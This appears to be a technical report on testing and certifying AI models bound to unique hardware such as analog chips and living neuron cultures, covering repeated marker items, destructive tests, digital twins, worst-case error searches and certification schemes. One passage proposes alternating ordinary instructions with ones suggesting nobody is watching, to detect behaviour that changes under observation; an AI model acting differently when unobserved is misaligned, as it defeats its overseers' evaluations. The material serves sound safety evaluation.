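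The evaluator can measure how far the unit has changed by giving it the same set of marker items at the start, middle and end of testing. If accuracy on them goes from 80% to 84% to 88%, the change was gradual, and the evaluator can adjust the other scores for when each trial took place. If accuracy goes from 80% to 88% and stays there, the change came early. Detecting such changes takes many markers. With 50 markers in each round, a change of up to 16 percentage points can't be distinguished from chance. With 400, that limit falls to five or six points, but at two minutes per marker, each round takes about 13 hours.

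Repeating the markers also gives the unit a chance to memorize them, so the evaluator should mix in new items of the same difficulty. If the unit improves only on the repeated items, it has memorized them. If it improves on both the repeated and the new items, it has improved through practice. If it declines on both, the cause could be fatigue, ageing or damage, and the evaluator can't tell which from the markers.

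Evaluators should keep some items unused until the last day. If the unit then scores 90% on items it has seen before and 80% on equally difficult new ones, ten points of its score on the old items came from memory. Each held-back item works only once per unit, and using it in a rehearsal counts as that one use. With a digital model, the evaluator could give the same item to a fresh copy any number of times. Held-back items cannot remove the effect of practice, because a unit that has answered thousands of similar questions may also do better on new ones.

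In a single-patient trial, doctors compare two conditions in one person by alternating between a drug and a placebo several times, in random order, with breaks for the drug to wear off. An evaluator could alternate in the same way between ordinary instructions and instructions suggesting that nobody is watching. If the instructions make no difference, either period in a pair is equally likely to score higher. With six pairs, the chance that the same instructions score higher every time is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%. With five pairs it is 6%, so an evaluator who only counts which instructions score higher needs at least six pairs to meet the usual 5% standard. With 100 two-minute trials per period, six pairs take 40 hours plus breaks.

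Alternating conditions on one unit works only if the effect of each condition wears off, and nobody knows how long that takes in a neural culture. Zhou and colleagues left two minutes between rounds of the same trial, where they hoped learning would persist, and also two minutes between trials with different settings, which they wanted to be independent. They varied the order of the settings but acknowledge that they cannot rule out carry-over. An evaluator could try breaks of different lengths to see when the previous condition stops affecting the results. If it never does, the remaining option is to give each unit only one condition and compare units, which brings back all the variation between them. Even when alternation works well, the results describe only the unit tested.

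### Tests that alter the only specimen

Evaluators retrain spare copies of digital models to bring out hidden abilities. They also disable parts of a copy to see which ones produce a behaviour, and read its internal state for signs of information missing from its answers.

Even reading a unique device can damage it. Suppose a weight is stored as charge on a 10-microfarad capacitor, and the evaluator measures it with a 10-megaohm probe. The charge drains through the probe with a time constant of 10 µF × 10 MΩ = 100 seconds, so the capacitor loses about 1% of its voltage for every second of measurement. Reading the conductances in a crossbar at low voltage usually leaves them intact. With living cells, the most informative methods often kill them. Zhou and colleagues identified the cell types in their cultures by staining them for particular proteins, a technique that normally requires killing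 the cells.

Whether disabling a part is reversible depends on the device. An engineer can switch off one column of a crossbar and switch it on again. In a neuron culture, the remaining cells may adapt to the loss and not return to their old behaviour when the part is restored. Further training is harder to undo because it overwrites the model. If a reference file exists, engineers can write it to the chip again, but this introduces new programming errors, so the restored unit is only similar to the original.

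A sensible plan therefore starts with the tests that change least:

| Step | Example | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Record the unit at rest | Temperature, supply voltage, spontaneous activity | Only what changes with time anyway |
| Ask ordinary items without feedback | Most of the test, including the markers | Working memory, and in a culture perhaps the connections |
| Switch parts off reversibly | One column of a crossbar, a few electrodes | The remaining parts, if they can learn |
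| Read the stored state | Conductances, gate voltages | The weights, slightly |
| Ask items with feedback | Repeated rounds of a task | Learned behaviour |
| Train the unit further | Practice on a dangerous task | The model as a whole |
| Take the unit apart | Staining cells, cutting open a chip | Nothing survives |

The order of the steps can vary with the device. If reading is harmless, it should come early, because it gives a record for later comparison. After each step, the evaluator repeats the markers and continues only if any change is within the range expected from noise. Anyone else who wants to test the intact device has to do so before the first irreversible step, because no one can repeat the earlier work afterwards.

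Evaluators can also use sister units, made to the same design and preferably in the same batch, for the destructive steps. The case for this is strongest when engineers programmed all the units from one reference file, because the model survives in the file and only a chip is lost. When units are trained in place, each one is a separate model. If two hours of further training bring out a dangerous ability in a sister unit, the evaluator should assume that the other units can acquire it too until tests show otherwise. If the ability never appears, that is much weaker evidence about the other units, because the sister may have learned something different during its original training.

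At least two sisters are better than one, because the evaluator can train one and leave the other untrained for the same time. A culture also changes without training, so the comparison gives a first indication of how much of the change came from the training. Losing two units matters little in a fleet of 1,000, but in a fleet of 20 it removes a tenth of the developer's units. When no sister is available, the evaluator could put off the destructive tests until the owner is about to retire the unit. The results would come too late for any decision about that unit and would describe it in old age, but they could still inform the testing of its successors.

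### Renting living neurons

Of existing companies, Cortical Labs comes closest to selling access to such models. Its *Cortical Cloud* lets customers run programs on living neurons from a web browser. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that the company had unveiled a small data centre in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore. By August, a rack of 20 CL1s was running there (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*).

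Testing cultures in parallel on a rack saves time, but it doesn't increase the number of trials that any one culture can complete. Zhou and colleagues spread about 4,000 hours of testing over 26 cultures. A single culture would have needed 167 days of continuous testing, close to the six months for which a CL1 can keep cells alive.

In October the company presented HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1s. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked units performed better and were more resilient in learning tasks. For an evaluator, the 15 linked cultures are one specimen, not 15, because each may influence the others. If one dies and the company replaces it, the earlier results describe a group that no longer exists.

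Evaluators also need to check the equipment around the cells. Hogan and colleagues put consistency ahead of absolute accuracy. In their example, keeping a pulse the same in every trial matters more than whether it is exactly 1.1 or 1.2 microamperes. That suits repeated tests on one culture, but an evaluator comparing cultures in different machines should measure the currents. Otherwise, a difference between the machines could be mistaken for a difference between the cells.

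#### How much cultures differ

Most published figures concern electrical activity. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cortical cultures through their first five weeks. *Emergence of a Small-World Functional Network in Cultured Neurons*, which draws on earlier recordings of rat neurons, notes that cultures prepared together can differ more from each other than one culture changes from day to day, and that cultures from separate preparations differ even more. That study took all ten of its cultures from those that had survived five weeks, and an evaluator who selected units that way would learn nothing about the ones that died early.

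Results from human cells are similar. *Robust Generation of Person-Specific, Synchronously Active Neuronal Networks* reports that nine of twelve small clumps of neurons had the same pattern of bursts. Among those nine, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) was 18% for the length of the bursts, 21% for the interval between them, and 40% or more for some other measures. Variation also depends on the surface under the cells. In *Comparative analysis of surface coatings for human neural co-cultures*, the number of bursts after six weeks varied by less than 30% between wells coated with the protein fibronectin, and by 40% to 95% on other coatings.

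These differences would strongly affect how many cultures a test needs. To estimate a design's average to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 15 independent cultures if the coefficient of variation is 20%, and about 140 if it is 60%.

But two cultures with different burst rates might do a task equally well. Zhou and colleagues found that settings selected on some cultures also produced learning in others, which is encouraging, but their scores were averages over several cultures and so don't show how much individual cultures differ. Schottlender and colleagues used one culture and left comparisons between cultures to future work. Even that culture was not stable. In later experiments its activity became concentrated in one region, and accuracy fell despite their attempts to optimize the set-up.

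### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video in which 200,000 human neurons on a chip played *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered the corridors, fired its weapons and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software that connected the cells to the game.

That software has two parts that can learn. An encoder receives the state of the game and selects how to stimulate the cells. A decoder counts the cells' electrical pulses, called spikes, and turns the counts into moves. A learning algorithm on an ordinary computer adjusts both parts to increase the reward, while the cells receive separate feedback. If play improves, the encoder, the cells or the decoder may have learned.

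Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, highlighted a remark in Cole's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play by itself. Cole was describing an optional, more complex decoder, and suspected that random spikes from a simulator might have caused the problem. According to Cole's code documentation, *doom-neuron*, the decoder in the video was a simpler one that outputs a weighted sum of the spike counts.

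Cole also built in two controls, one that replaces the cells' spike counts with random numbers and one that replaces them with zeros. Cole reports that both result in "zero learning", while real spikes make a noticeable difference, and that the reward still improved when the encoder was frozen during testing. The documentation includes no figures for these results.

The zero control proves less than it seems to. The simple decoder computes its scores for the possible moves as

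scores = W · s

where s is the list of spike counts and W the decoder's weights. If s is zero, every score is zero whatever W is, so the decoder can't learn anything. The control would have failed even if the cells contributed nothing useful.

The random control is more informative, but it can't distinguish cells that learn from cells that merely pass on the encoder's decisions. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* compares the cells to an unreliable game controller in the hands of the algorithm. Cutting the cable of a controller also stops the game, which doesn't show that the controller was playing. Other controls could separate the possibilities:

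| What produces the play | Random numbers replace the spikes | Encoder and decoder both frozen | A fixed electronic relay replaces the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder, through a fixed habit | Play is no worse | No improvement | Play is no worse |
| The encoder, using the cells as a relay | Play collapses | No improvement | Play is no worse |
| Cells that learn | Play collapses | Play still improves | Play is worse |

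Cole mentions freezing only the encoder, so the decoder may have kept learning. Cognitive Wonderland also calls for a comparison with the algorithm controlling the game directly, and found no evidence that anyone had made one. Scientific American reports that the cells and algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but gives no scores.

#### The 601 runs

Buntz (2026) tried Cole's controls for the trade magazine R&D World in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, with 451 runs on a rented processor and 150 on a laptop. None of the runs used living cells. Buntz counted a run as a breakthrough if it scored above −600 (the lowest score is −1,000). On the rented processor, 27% of runs with the "intact" signal were breakthroughs, compared with 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. The best scores were −100, −330 and −380.

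The 451 runs are weaker evidence than 451 independent runs would be. They came from 15 random starting points, with ten runs in a row from each, and Buntz found that some starting points led to rapid improvement while others led to none. If the runs were independent and divided equally among the three signals, the gap between 27% and 7% would be almost five standard errors. If differences between starting points accounted for half of the variance, the 150 or so runs for each signal would provide only as much information as about 27 independent runs, and the gap would be two standard errors.

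A larger problem is that there were no cells to produce the "intact" signal. Buntz does not name its source, but it was probably the simulator that Cortical Labs provides for writing programs without a device. The simulator generates random spikes unless the user supplies a recording or another source, and Cole's documentation also describes its spikes as random. If the signal came from the simulator's random spikes, the runs compared two kinds of noise, and the 27% cannot reflect any knowledge of the game in the signal. The decoder may have learned a useful habit more easily from the simulator's whole-number spike counts than from Cole's random control, which uses values between 0 and 1. Buntz concluded that the structure of the signal matters, but accepted that a software-only test can't show whether living neurons learn.

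Zhou and colleagues came closer to an answer with their simpler food-finding task. They kept the encoder and decoder fixed throughout each trial, so only the cells could change. With the best settings, the share of correct actions rose by 3.3 points per round. In dishes with the nutrient fluid but no cells, it stayed near 9%. When the researchers replayed the successful recordings and assigned the regions of the chip to the wrong actions, the rise disappeared on average. It partly survived when they swapped only left and right, because the cultures had mainly learned when to move forward. After the same number of steps, the cultures also scored 18% to 25% higher than a conventional learning program that played directly, without cells. Comparing the top 1% of settings overstates the cultures' advantage, since the researchers picked those settings for their high scores. But picking high total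 scores would not by itself produce a rise from round to round.

An evaluator could run a similar test on living cells playing *Doom*. The evaluator would freeze the encoder and decoder, then switch the decoder at random between live spikes and spikes recorded from the same culture on another day. The recording would have the cells' natural rhythm but no connection to the current game. While the decoder used the recording, the culture would receive rewards for moves it had not made, which might undo what it had learned. The evaluator would therefore also need cultures whose decoders receive only live spikes, and enough of them to account for differences between cultures.

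## Testing a digital substitute instead of the device

An evaluator could freely copy and reset a software substitute for a hardware-bound device. But results from the substitute apply to the device only if the two behave alike, and the evaluator can establish that only by testing the device too.

### Four substitutes

The simplest substitute is the reference file. The developer already has it, and it contains none of the chip's errors.

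A simulator adds typical errors to the reference file. *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gives engineers two ways to set the size of those errors. They can measure single memory cells, recording how much each stored level varies, how many cells are stuck and how the values drift. Or they can measure how far the column sums are from the correct values, on a finished chip or in a detailed circuit simulation. The program then draws random errors of that size, so each draw represents a chip that the factory might produce rather than a specific existing chip.

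A digital twin is a model of one particular unit, built from measurements of that unit's components. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes a twin of the analog research chip BrainScaleS-2. The twin has a lookup table for every memory cell, which the researchers filled in by switching on one cell at a time. It also has a fitted curve for each column, because the output levels off when many cells are active together. Finally, it adds random noise as large as the noise in repeated measurements.

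An imitator is a digital model trained only on the unit's inputs and outputs. In *Training Hybrid Neural Networks with Multimode Optical Nonlinearities Using Digital Twins*, Oguz, Suter and colleagues (2025) made one for an optical fibre that scrambles laser pulses. They sent patterns of light through the fibre, photographed the output and trained a network with 70 million weights to predict the photographs. They call this network a digital twin, and there is no sharp boundary between imitators and digital twins. The difference still matters to an evaluator who isn't allowed to open the device, because making an imitator requires no internal measurements. Hinton suggested the same procedure, called distillation, for transferring a mortal model's knowledge to other hardware.

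| Substitute | Where it is possible | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reference file | Programmed chips | The model that the engineers meant to install passes |
| Simulator with typical noise | Programmed chips | Most chips of the design would pass, if their errors resemble the simulated ones |
| Digital twin | Programmed chips, and units trained in place if someone can measure their components | This unit would probably pass, for inputs and conditions in which the twin has matched it |
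| Imitator | Any unit that stays the same long enough to record | The same, but only for inputs similar to the recorded ones |

A culture of living neurons changes while the evaluator records it, so an imitator built from the recording would reproduce an earlier state of the culture. Units trained in place stay the same for longer, but a digital twin of one has to be very precise. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports experiments on a circuit in which changing some gate voltages often changes the network's output by the same amount. To predict that output to within a millivolt, an engineer would have to know those voltages to within a millivolt.

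Measuring every component of every unit takes a lot of work. *LCAP* proposes reusing data from earlier optical chips. The method first learns the correction that all chips share, then uses a few outputs from a new chip to estimate what is specific to it. A digital twin built this way would probably be least reliable for a chip with a defect that none of the earlier chips had.

### How closely substitutes match the hardware

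A reference file can match its chip closely. *High-precision programming of large-scale ring resonator circuits with minimal pre-calibration* (2024) describes an image classifier that scored 97.0% both on an optical chip and in software, and confused the same classes equally often in both.

In *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network* (2025), Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues trained a network of four coupled oscillators in software to recognise handwritten digits, then set up the same network on an analog computer and ran 10,000 test images on it. The two versions gave the same answer on only 28.39% of the images, although the voltages followed the simulated curves well in most cases. An evaluator who compared only the voltages would therefore have accepted the software as a substitute. The software had learned to distinguish some digits by differences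 too small for the analog computer to reproduce. The researchers then retrained only the last step, which turns voltages into an answer, using voltages from the analog computer. The analog computer's accuracy rose to 75.5%, compared with 73.75% for the software after the same treatment.

The BrainScaleS-2 researchers compared several kinds of model of the chip on one spoken-keyword recognition task with 12 possible answers. They trained a network on each model and then moved the network to the chip.

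| Model of the chip used in training | Accuracy in software | Accuracy on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain digital weights) | 80.8% | 12.3% |
| Typical random noise | 80.5% | 18.4% |
| Twin built from measured components | 76.0% | 41.0% |
| Learned imitation of each column | 76.6% | 53.4% |

The top row is a direct test of a reference file as a substitute, and the file was useless for predicting the chip's accuracy. The two bottom rows are harder to interpret because training can exploit errors in a model of the chip. A twin might therefore predict how an already finished network behaves better than these gaps suggest.

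The learned imitation also revealed that the chip's sums depend on the order in which signals arrive. When the researchers withheld the order of the inputs from the imitation, accuracy on the chip fell from 53.4% to 44.5%. The twin lacked this effect because they had built it on the assumption that order makes no difference, as in ordinary arithmetic. Engineers who build a twin from components can include only the effects they know about.

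Random noise also leaves out errors that depend on the input. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such error. When many cells in a column carry current at once, the wire's resistance lowers the voltage across them, so each cell's error depends on the rest of the input. Networks trained with simple random noise performed poorly under this effect. The researchers' model reproduces the effect closely, but they checked it against a detailed circuit simulation, not a chip. An unusual input could cause a larger voltage drop than any ordinary one.

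Good agreement for one component doesn't guarantee good agreement for a network. In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection*, Van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues (2026) made twins of two tiny silicon devices that turn seven voltages into one current. The twins' errors had standard deviations of 1 to 2 nanoamperes. When the researchers put a real device into one layer of a trained network, its output stayed within the error they had allowed for, and they consider the twin adequate for the range of voltages used there. Their accuracy figures for complete image classifiers come from the twins, so those figures don't show how errors would build up across a physical network. Even for the much simpler Edinburgh chips, the software model predicted a loss of 0.39 points, but the engineers measured 0.84 to 2.18.

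#### New inputs and the passage of time

Oguz and colleagues found that new inputs can make a digital imitator inaccurate faster than drift in the equipment does. Their imitator's error was about 1% while they kept updating it with fresh measurements. When they froze it and let training change the patterns going into the fibre, the error rose to nearly 10%. When the inputs stayed the same, drift increased the error only slightly. They also note that training an imitator on random inputs widens its range but makes it less precise for any particular kind of input, because its capacity is limited. An evaluator who wants one imitator for both everyday questions and elaborate attacks may face the same trade-off.

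Figures on decay over time are rare. *Efficient training of a 128-modes 3D continuously coupled photonic chip* (2026) describes an optical chip left without manual recalibration for several days. The loss measuring the difference between its old and new outputs reached 0.238 ± 0.0002. Even a digital twin that matched the chip perfectly on the first day would have been wrong by about that much. Other devices need calibration far more often. The optical network in *All-Optical Neural Network by First-Photon Detection* (2026) runs calibration patterns every 40 measurements, after which the remaining drift changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

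These figures don't show how long twins stay accurate in general, so evaluators have to measure this for each unit by repeating a set of marker items on the device. They could also set a limit in advance beyond which they stop using the twin. *CP²N²* (2026) describes control software with a similar rule. The software monitors drift and the age of the calibration, and switches the work to a digital processor when the device is no longer fit for use. Its developers have tried the rule only on simulated devices.

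### Checking a substitute against its unit

To validate a substitute, the evaluator freezes it and tests it on items that were not used to fit it. The evaluator records the substitute's predictions before running the same items on the device, so that nobody can adjust the substitute to match the device's answers. If the developer made the substitute, the evaluator should choose the items.

The evaluator then compares the twin with the unit item by item and subtracts the disagreement that noise alone would cause, as in a comparison of two units. They should separately count the items on which the twin behaves safely but the unit does not, because testing only the twin would miss those failures.

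A high rate of agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a unit does something dangerous on one ordinary input in 10,000, and its twin never does but otherwise matches it. The two agree on 99.99% of inputs, and a comparison on 3,000 ordinary inputs would show no difference 74% of the time. The fitting process makes this worse because it reduces the average error, and rare inputs contribute almost nothing to that average.

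The comparison therefore has to include inputs on which the unit fails. If the twin predicts 59 out of 59 such failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the twin misses no more than 5% of failures of that kind. Collecting 59 failures at a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 590,000 trials, or more than two years at two minutes each. With inputs designed to provoke failures that work one time in ten, it would take about 590 trials, or 20 hours. These inputs have to come from a source other than the twin, such as published attacks or failures of sister units, because inputs found using the twin would mostly expose failures that it already reproduces.

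The validation report should state the conditions of the comparison, for example English prompts of up to 500 words, at 20°C to 25°C, within two weeks of the last calibration. The substitute is untested outside those conditions, even if it is probably still accurate.

### The worst possible chip and the worst 1%

An evaluator can simulate far more chips than any factory would lend. However, researchers at the University of Notre Dame have shown that estimates of how bad a chip could be depend heavily on the search method. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work, which began with *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022).

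Yan and colleagues assumed that engineers correct each weight until it is within 0.03 of its target. They then looked for the combination of permitted errors that does the most damage. If W stands for the intended weights and ΔW for the errors, the problem is to

minimise the number of correct answers from f(W + ΔW, x), with every error in ΔW between −0.03 and +0.03

where f is the network and x runs over the test images. The number of correct answers changes in jumps, which gives a search algorithm no direction to follow. The researchers replaced it with a smoother quantity based on the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one. They could then use gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to make the network worse. For comparison, they simulated 100,000 chips with random errors inside the same limits.

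| Network and task | Accuracy without errors | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Worst found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, small photographs in 10 classes | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, the same photographs | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, photographs in 1,000 classes | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

For VGG-16, the random simulation took 218 days of computing, while the search took less than three. The worst LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 on the images it got wrong and 0.47 on those it got right, so a safeguard that accepted only confident answers would have let most of the mistakes through.

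A rough calculation shows why random simulation misses these cases. Suppose a network has N weights, and an error of a given size in any of them shifts the score of an answer by the same amount. If every error is at its limit in the harmful direction, the total shift is proportional to N × 0.03. If the errors are random and spread evenly between the limits, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is proportional to √N × 0.03/√3. The worst case is therefore √(3N) standard deviations from the average. For a million weights, that is more than 1,700 standard deviations, which no feasible number of random draws would reach.

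The same calculation is also a good reason not to worry about such chips, because if real errors are as random as the simulated ones, a factory will almost certainly never produce the worst combination by accident. Qin and colleagues accept that such cases "may be exceedingly rare" and make a poor target for engineers. They prefer the *k*-th percentile performance, a measure used earlier in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023). With *k* = 1, the usual choice, this is the accuracy that all but the worst 1% of simulated chips reach. For 10,000 simulated chips, it is about the 100th-lowest accuracy. Ten noise runs, like those behind the simulated refusal rates, are far too few to estimate it.

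The percentile suits claims about a fleet, such as "99% of these chips refuse at least 70% of harmful requests". The evaluator has to compute it for the refusal rate, since a percentile of accuracy could hide a drop in refusals. If a developer sells 1,000 chips, about ten can be expected to refuse less than 70% of harmful requests, and the percentile doesn't show how much less. Where one bad chip could kill someone, the evaluator would need a much smaller percentile and a correspondingly larger simulation.

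The worst-case search suits the claim that no chip within the tolerance can fail badly. Finding one bad combination of errors disproves that claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. In *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), a faster search found a worst-case accuracy of 1.51% for ConvNet, compared with 4.27% from the original search. The same paper presents a training method that raises worst-case accuracy by up to 33%. The search also suits the threat of someone deliberately altering the weights while keeping each one within its limits, because an attacker does not choose errors at random.

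The worst cases may not be that rare, because the simulation and the percentile both assume that errors in different cells are independent. Heat, ageing or a miscalibrated programming machine can push thousands of cells in the same direction. Such a shared shift is unlikely to match the worst combination exactly, but it could do much more harm than independent errors of the same size. An evaluator should ask the developer to simulate shared shifts as well, with sizes taken from measurements of real chips.

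Neither measure can certify an individual chip. The 2022 study concludes that safety-critical uses may require testing every programmed chip, because sampling might miss a disastrous one. If the evaluator can read a particular chip's conductances, they can add its actual errors to the reference file and run the result. This simple twin is more informative about that chip than any number of simulated chips.

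### Which tests can move to a substitute

Evaluators can do almost all of the search for failures on a digital twin. They can try a million inputs on copies of the twin, then run the few hundred most worrying ones on the physical device. If the device also fails, the failure is real, even if the twin is inaccurate. If the device does not fail, the twin may have been wrong, or the failure may appear only on other devices.

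Evaluators can begin testing the shared design on the reference file. If the model in the file gives dangerous instructions, chips programmed from it probably will too, unless noise suppresses the behaviour. Evaluators can also retrain copies of the file to look for hidden abilities without altering a chip. A pass is weaker evidence about the chips than a failure, because noise can make safeguards less effective. In the simulations, it made Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests.

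Measuring a failure rate can move partly. The evaluator runs the twin on a very large set of items and the unit on a random sample of them, then corrects the twin's result:

estimated failure rate of the unit = T + (u − t)

The unit's failure rate is estimated as T + (u − t), where T is the twin's failure rate on the full set, and u and t are the failure rates of the unit and the twin on the sample. Suppose the twin fails on 8% of a million items. In a sample of 400, the unit fails on 38 items, and the twin fails on 30 of those 38 and no others. The estimate is 8 + (9.5 − 7.5) = 10%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 400 trials on the unit alone would give 9.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points, and matching the twin-assisted precision would take more than four times as many trials. The method stays valid when the twin is inaccurate, because the sample corrects for its errors,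 but the gain in precision is smaller. There is no gain for rare failures that the twin never reproduces.

The evaluator still needs the full number of trials on the unit to rule out such failures. Tests of how temperature, supply voltage and age affect the unit must also be run on it, and so must the comparisons that keep a twin valid. If the model learns during use, tests of how it will change also require the unit, because a substitute fitted to its past answers may not learn the same things from new experience.

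## Certifying designs, batches and single devices

A certificate lets customers and regulators act on an evaluator's results without studying them. Bodies that certify other products issue certificates for a design, a production process, a batch or a single unit. In type approval, the body certifies a design based on tests of one or a few specimens, while in unit verification it certifies one device based on tests of that device.

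### The European conformity modules

When EU lawmakers write safety rules for a type of product, they choose from a standard set of certification procedures, called modules, defined in Decision 768/2008/EC. A notified body does most of the independent work. This is a testing organisation that an EU government has approved for the task and that the manufacturer chooses.

| Module | What the notified body examines | What its approval covers |
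|---|---|---|
| B, type examination | The technical design, with or without specimens | The design |
| D, production quality assurance | The factory's quality system | The production process |
| F, product verification | Every product, or a random sample from each batch | Each product, or the batch |
| G, unit verification | One product and its documents | That product |

Module B can take three forms. The notified body tests a specimen of the complete product, studies the documents and tests only critical parts, or relies on the documents alone. Relying on documents alone could not work for a unit trained in place, because the documents do not record what the unit has learned. The certificate must include everything needed to check later products against the approved type. For programmed chips, that could be the reference file, the permitted error on each weight and the permitted range of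 test scores. Units trained in place have no intended weights, so the certificate could give only the circuit, the training procedure and the permitted range of test scores.

A type examination covers only the design, so manufacturers combine it with a module for production. Under Module D, the notified body audits the factory and may visit unannounced to test products. The manufacturer has to report any planned change to its quality system. This requirement would suit analog chips well, since a new programming machine could shift the errors of every chip it programs. But the notified body doesn't have to test any particular chip.

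Under Module F, the manufacturer decides whether the notified body tests every product or a sample. Sampling requires homogeneous batches, and a developer who trains each unit in place would have trouble providing them. If a batch passes, all its products are approved except any that failed in the sample. A customer can therefore receive an approved chip that nobody outside the factory has tested, even when other chips in its batch are faulty.

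Module G does not require an approved type. The notified body examines the documents for one product, tests that product and issues a certificate for it. It is the natural choice for a large one-off device.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators certify the design, the factory and each aircraft. In the United States, the FAA issues a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets the safety rules. Some of these tests destroy the specimen. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and in 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times that load. A production certificate covers the factory's quality system. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. An aircraft built under a production certificate gets one without further proof, although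 the FAA may inspect it first. The manufacturer also test-flies every new aircraft.

A standard airworthiness certificate stays valid as long as the owner keeps the aircraft registered and maintains it according to the rules, which for most small private aircraft include a yearly inspection. If a repair may have noticeably changed how an aircraft flies, a pilot must test-fly it before it carries passengers.

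Engineers can break one wing and infer the strength of others because they can check that the wings are alike. Inspectors compare each wing's dimensions and materials with the drawings, and a wing that matches will carry about the same load. An evaluator can similarly check a programmed chip by comparing its conductances with the reference file. For a unit trained in place, a match with the circuit diagram is poor evidence of how the unit will behave.

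The factor of 1.5 also leaves room for differences between wings. AI evaluators could derive a similar margin from the variation between units. Suppose a regulator wants 95% of units to refuse at least 70% of harmful requests. If refusal rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, as in the simulations of the original Phi-3-mini, the design's average must be at least 70 + 1.645 × 6.7 = 81%. For the retrained version, which has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an average of 74% is enough. This margin covers only differences between units, so it doesn't account for kinds of harmful requests that nobody tested.

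### Meters and scales

Measuring instruments resemble analog chips more closely, because each has its own errors and drifts with age. Under the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive, the manufacturer of a water meter can have the type examined under Module B and then use either Module D or Module F for production. A cold-water meter's error may be at most 2% over most of its flow range.

National law governs meters once they are in use. In Germany, a household cold-water meter must be verified again or replaced after six years. A utility can extend that period for a group of similar meters by removing a random sample and showing that those meters are still accurate. Meters in use may generally have twice the error allowed at verification, which leaves room for drift. The verification can lapse early if someone breaks the seal or makes a repair that could affect the readings.

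Moving an instrument can also make its verification worthless. Many scales measure force, so their readings depend on local gravity. A scale adjusted in Singapore would show a 10-kilogram weight as about 10.04 kilograms in Helsinki, where gravity is about 0.4% stronger. EU rules therefore allow the last stage of verification for gravity-sensitive scales to take place where the owner will use them.

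The comparison fails mainly because a meter has a short specification and a general AI model does not. A meter measures one quantity, within a stated range and with a stated maximum error. That error usually changes smoothly with the flow, so tests at a few flow rates are a good guide to the error at rates in between. A user with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could give a model any of 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but even among sensible questions, a model may answer one safely and fail on another that differs by a single word.

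An evaluator can certify a hardware-bound model much like a meter if the claim is narrow enough. Tests can support a claim such as "This unit recognises these 12 spoken commands at least 95% of the time between 20°C and 25°C", but "This unit is safe" has no comparable specification to test against.

### Cell therapies made for one patient

Some cancer treatments are made for a single person. In CAR-T therapy, a manufacturer takes a patient's own immune cells, alters their genes so that they attack the cancer, multiplies them and returns them to the hospital. Each patient's product is its own batch. Before releasing it, a laboratory tests a sample for contamination, for the share of living cells and for signs that the cells will work. The patient cannot receive the cells used in those tests. If the product contains 200 million cells and the tests use 10 million, they use up 5% of it.

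Manufacturers spare patients' cells by trying out the production process on cells from healthy volunteers. When they change the process, they can split one donor's cells into two portions and compare the old and new versions without differences between donors affecting the result, but nobody can split a trained device this way.

Time is also short, and the standard sterility test, in which technicians wait for microbes to grow, takes 14 days. Doctors sometimes give the cells based on preliminary results, with a plan for treating the patient if the test later comes back positive. They may even use a product that misses its specification when the patient has no better option.

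Evaluators could release a unique AI device provisionally, before testing is complete. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the owner could start using the device with a person checking every output, while the evaluator continues the trials at night. But the device may harm people who never agreed to its use, unlike an imperfect medical treatment, where the patient accepts the risk for themselves.

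Evaluators cannot test a hardware-bound model by sampling part of it. Cells in a well-mixed bag are similar enough for a small portion to represent the rest, but one-twentieth of a trained network does not represent the whole. Testing a hardware-bound model uses up resources such as its working life and the supply of test items that are new to it.

### How the EU AI Act would apply

The AI Act has no special rules for hardware-bound models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's requirements depend on the risk of each use, with stricter requirements for certain high-risk systems. An amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the stricter requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

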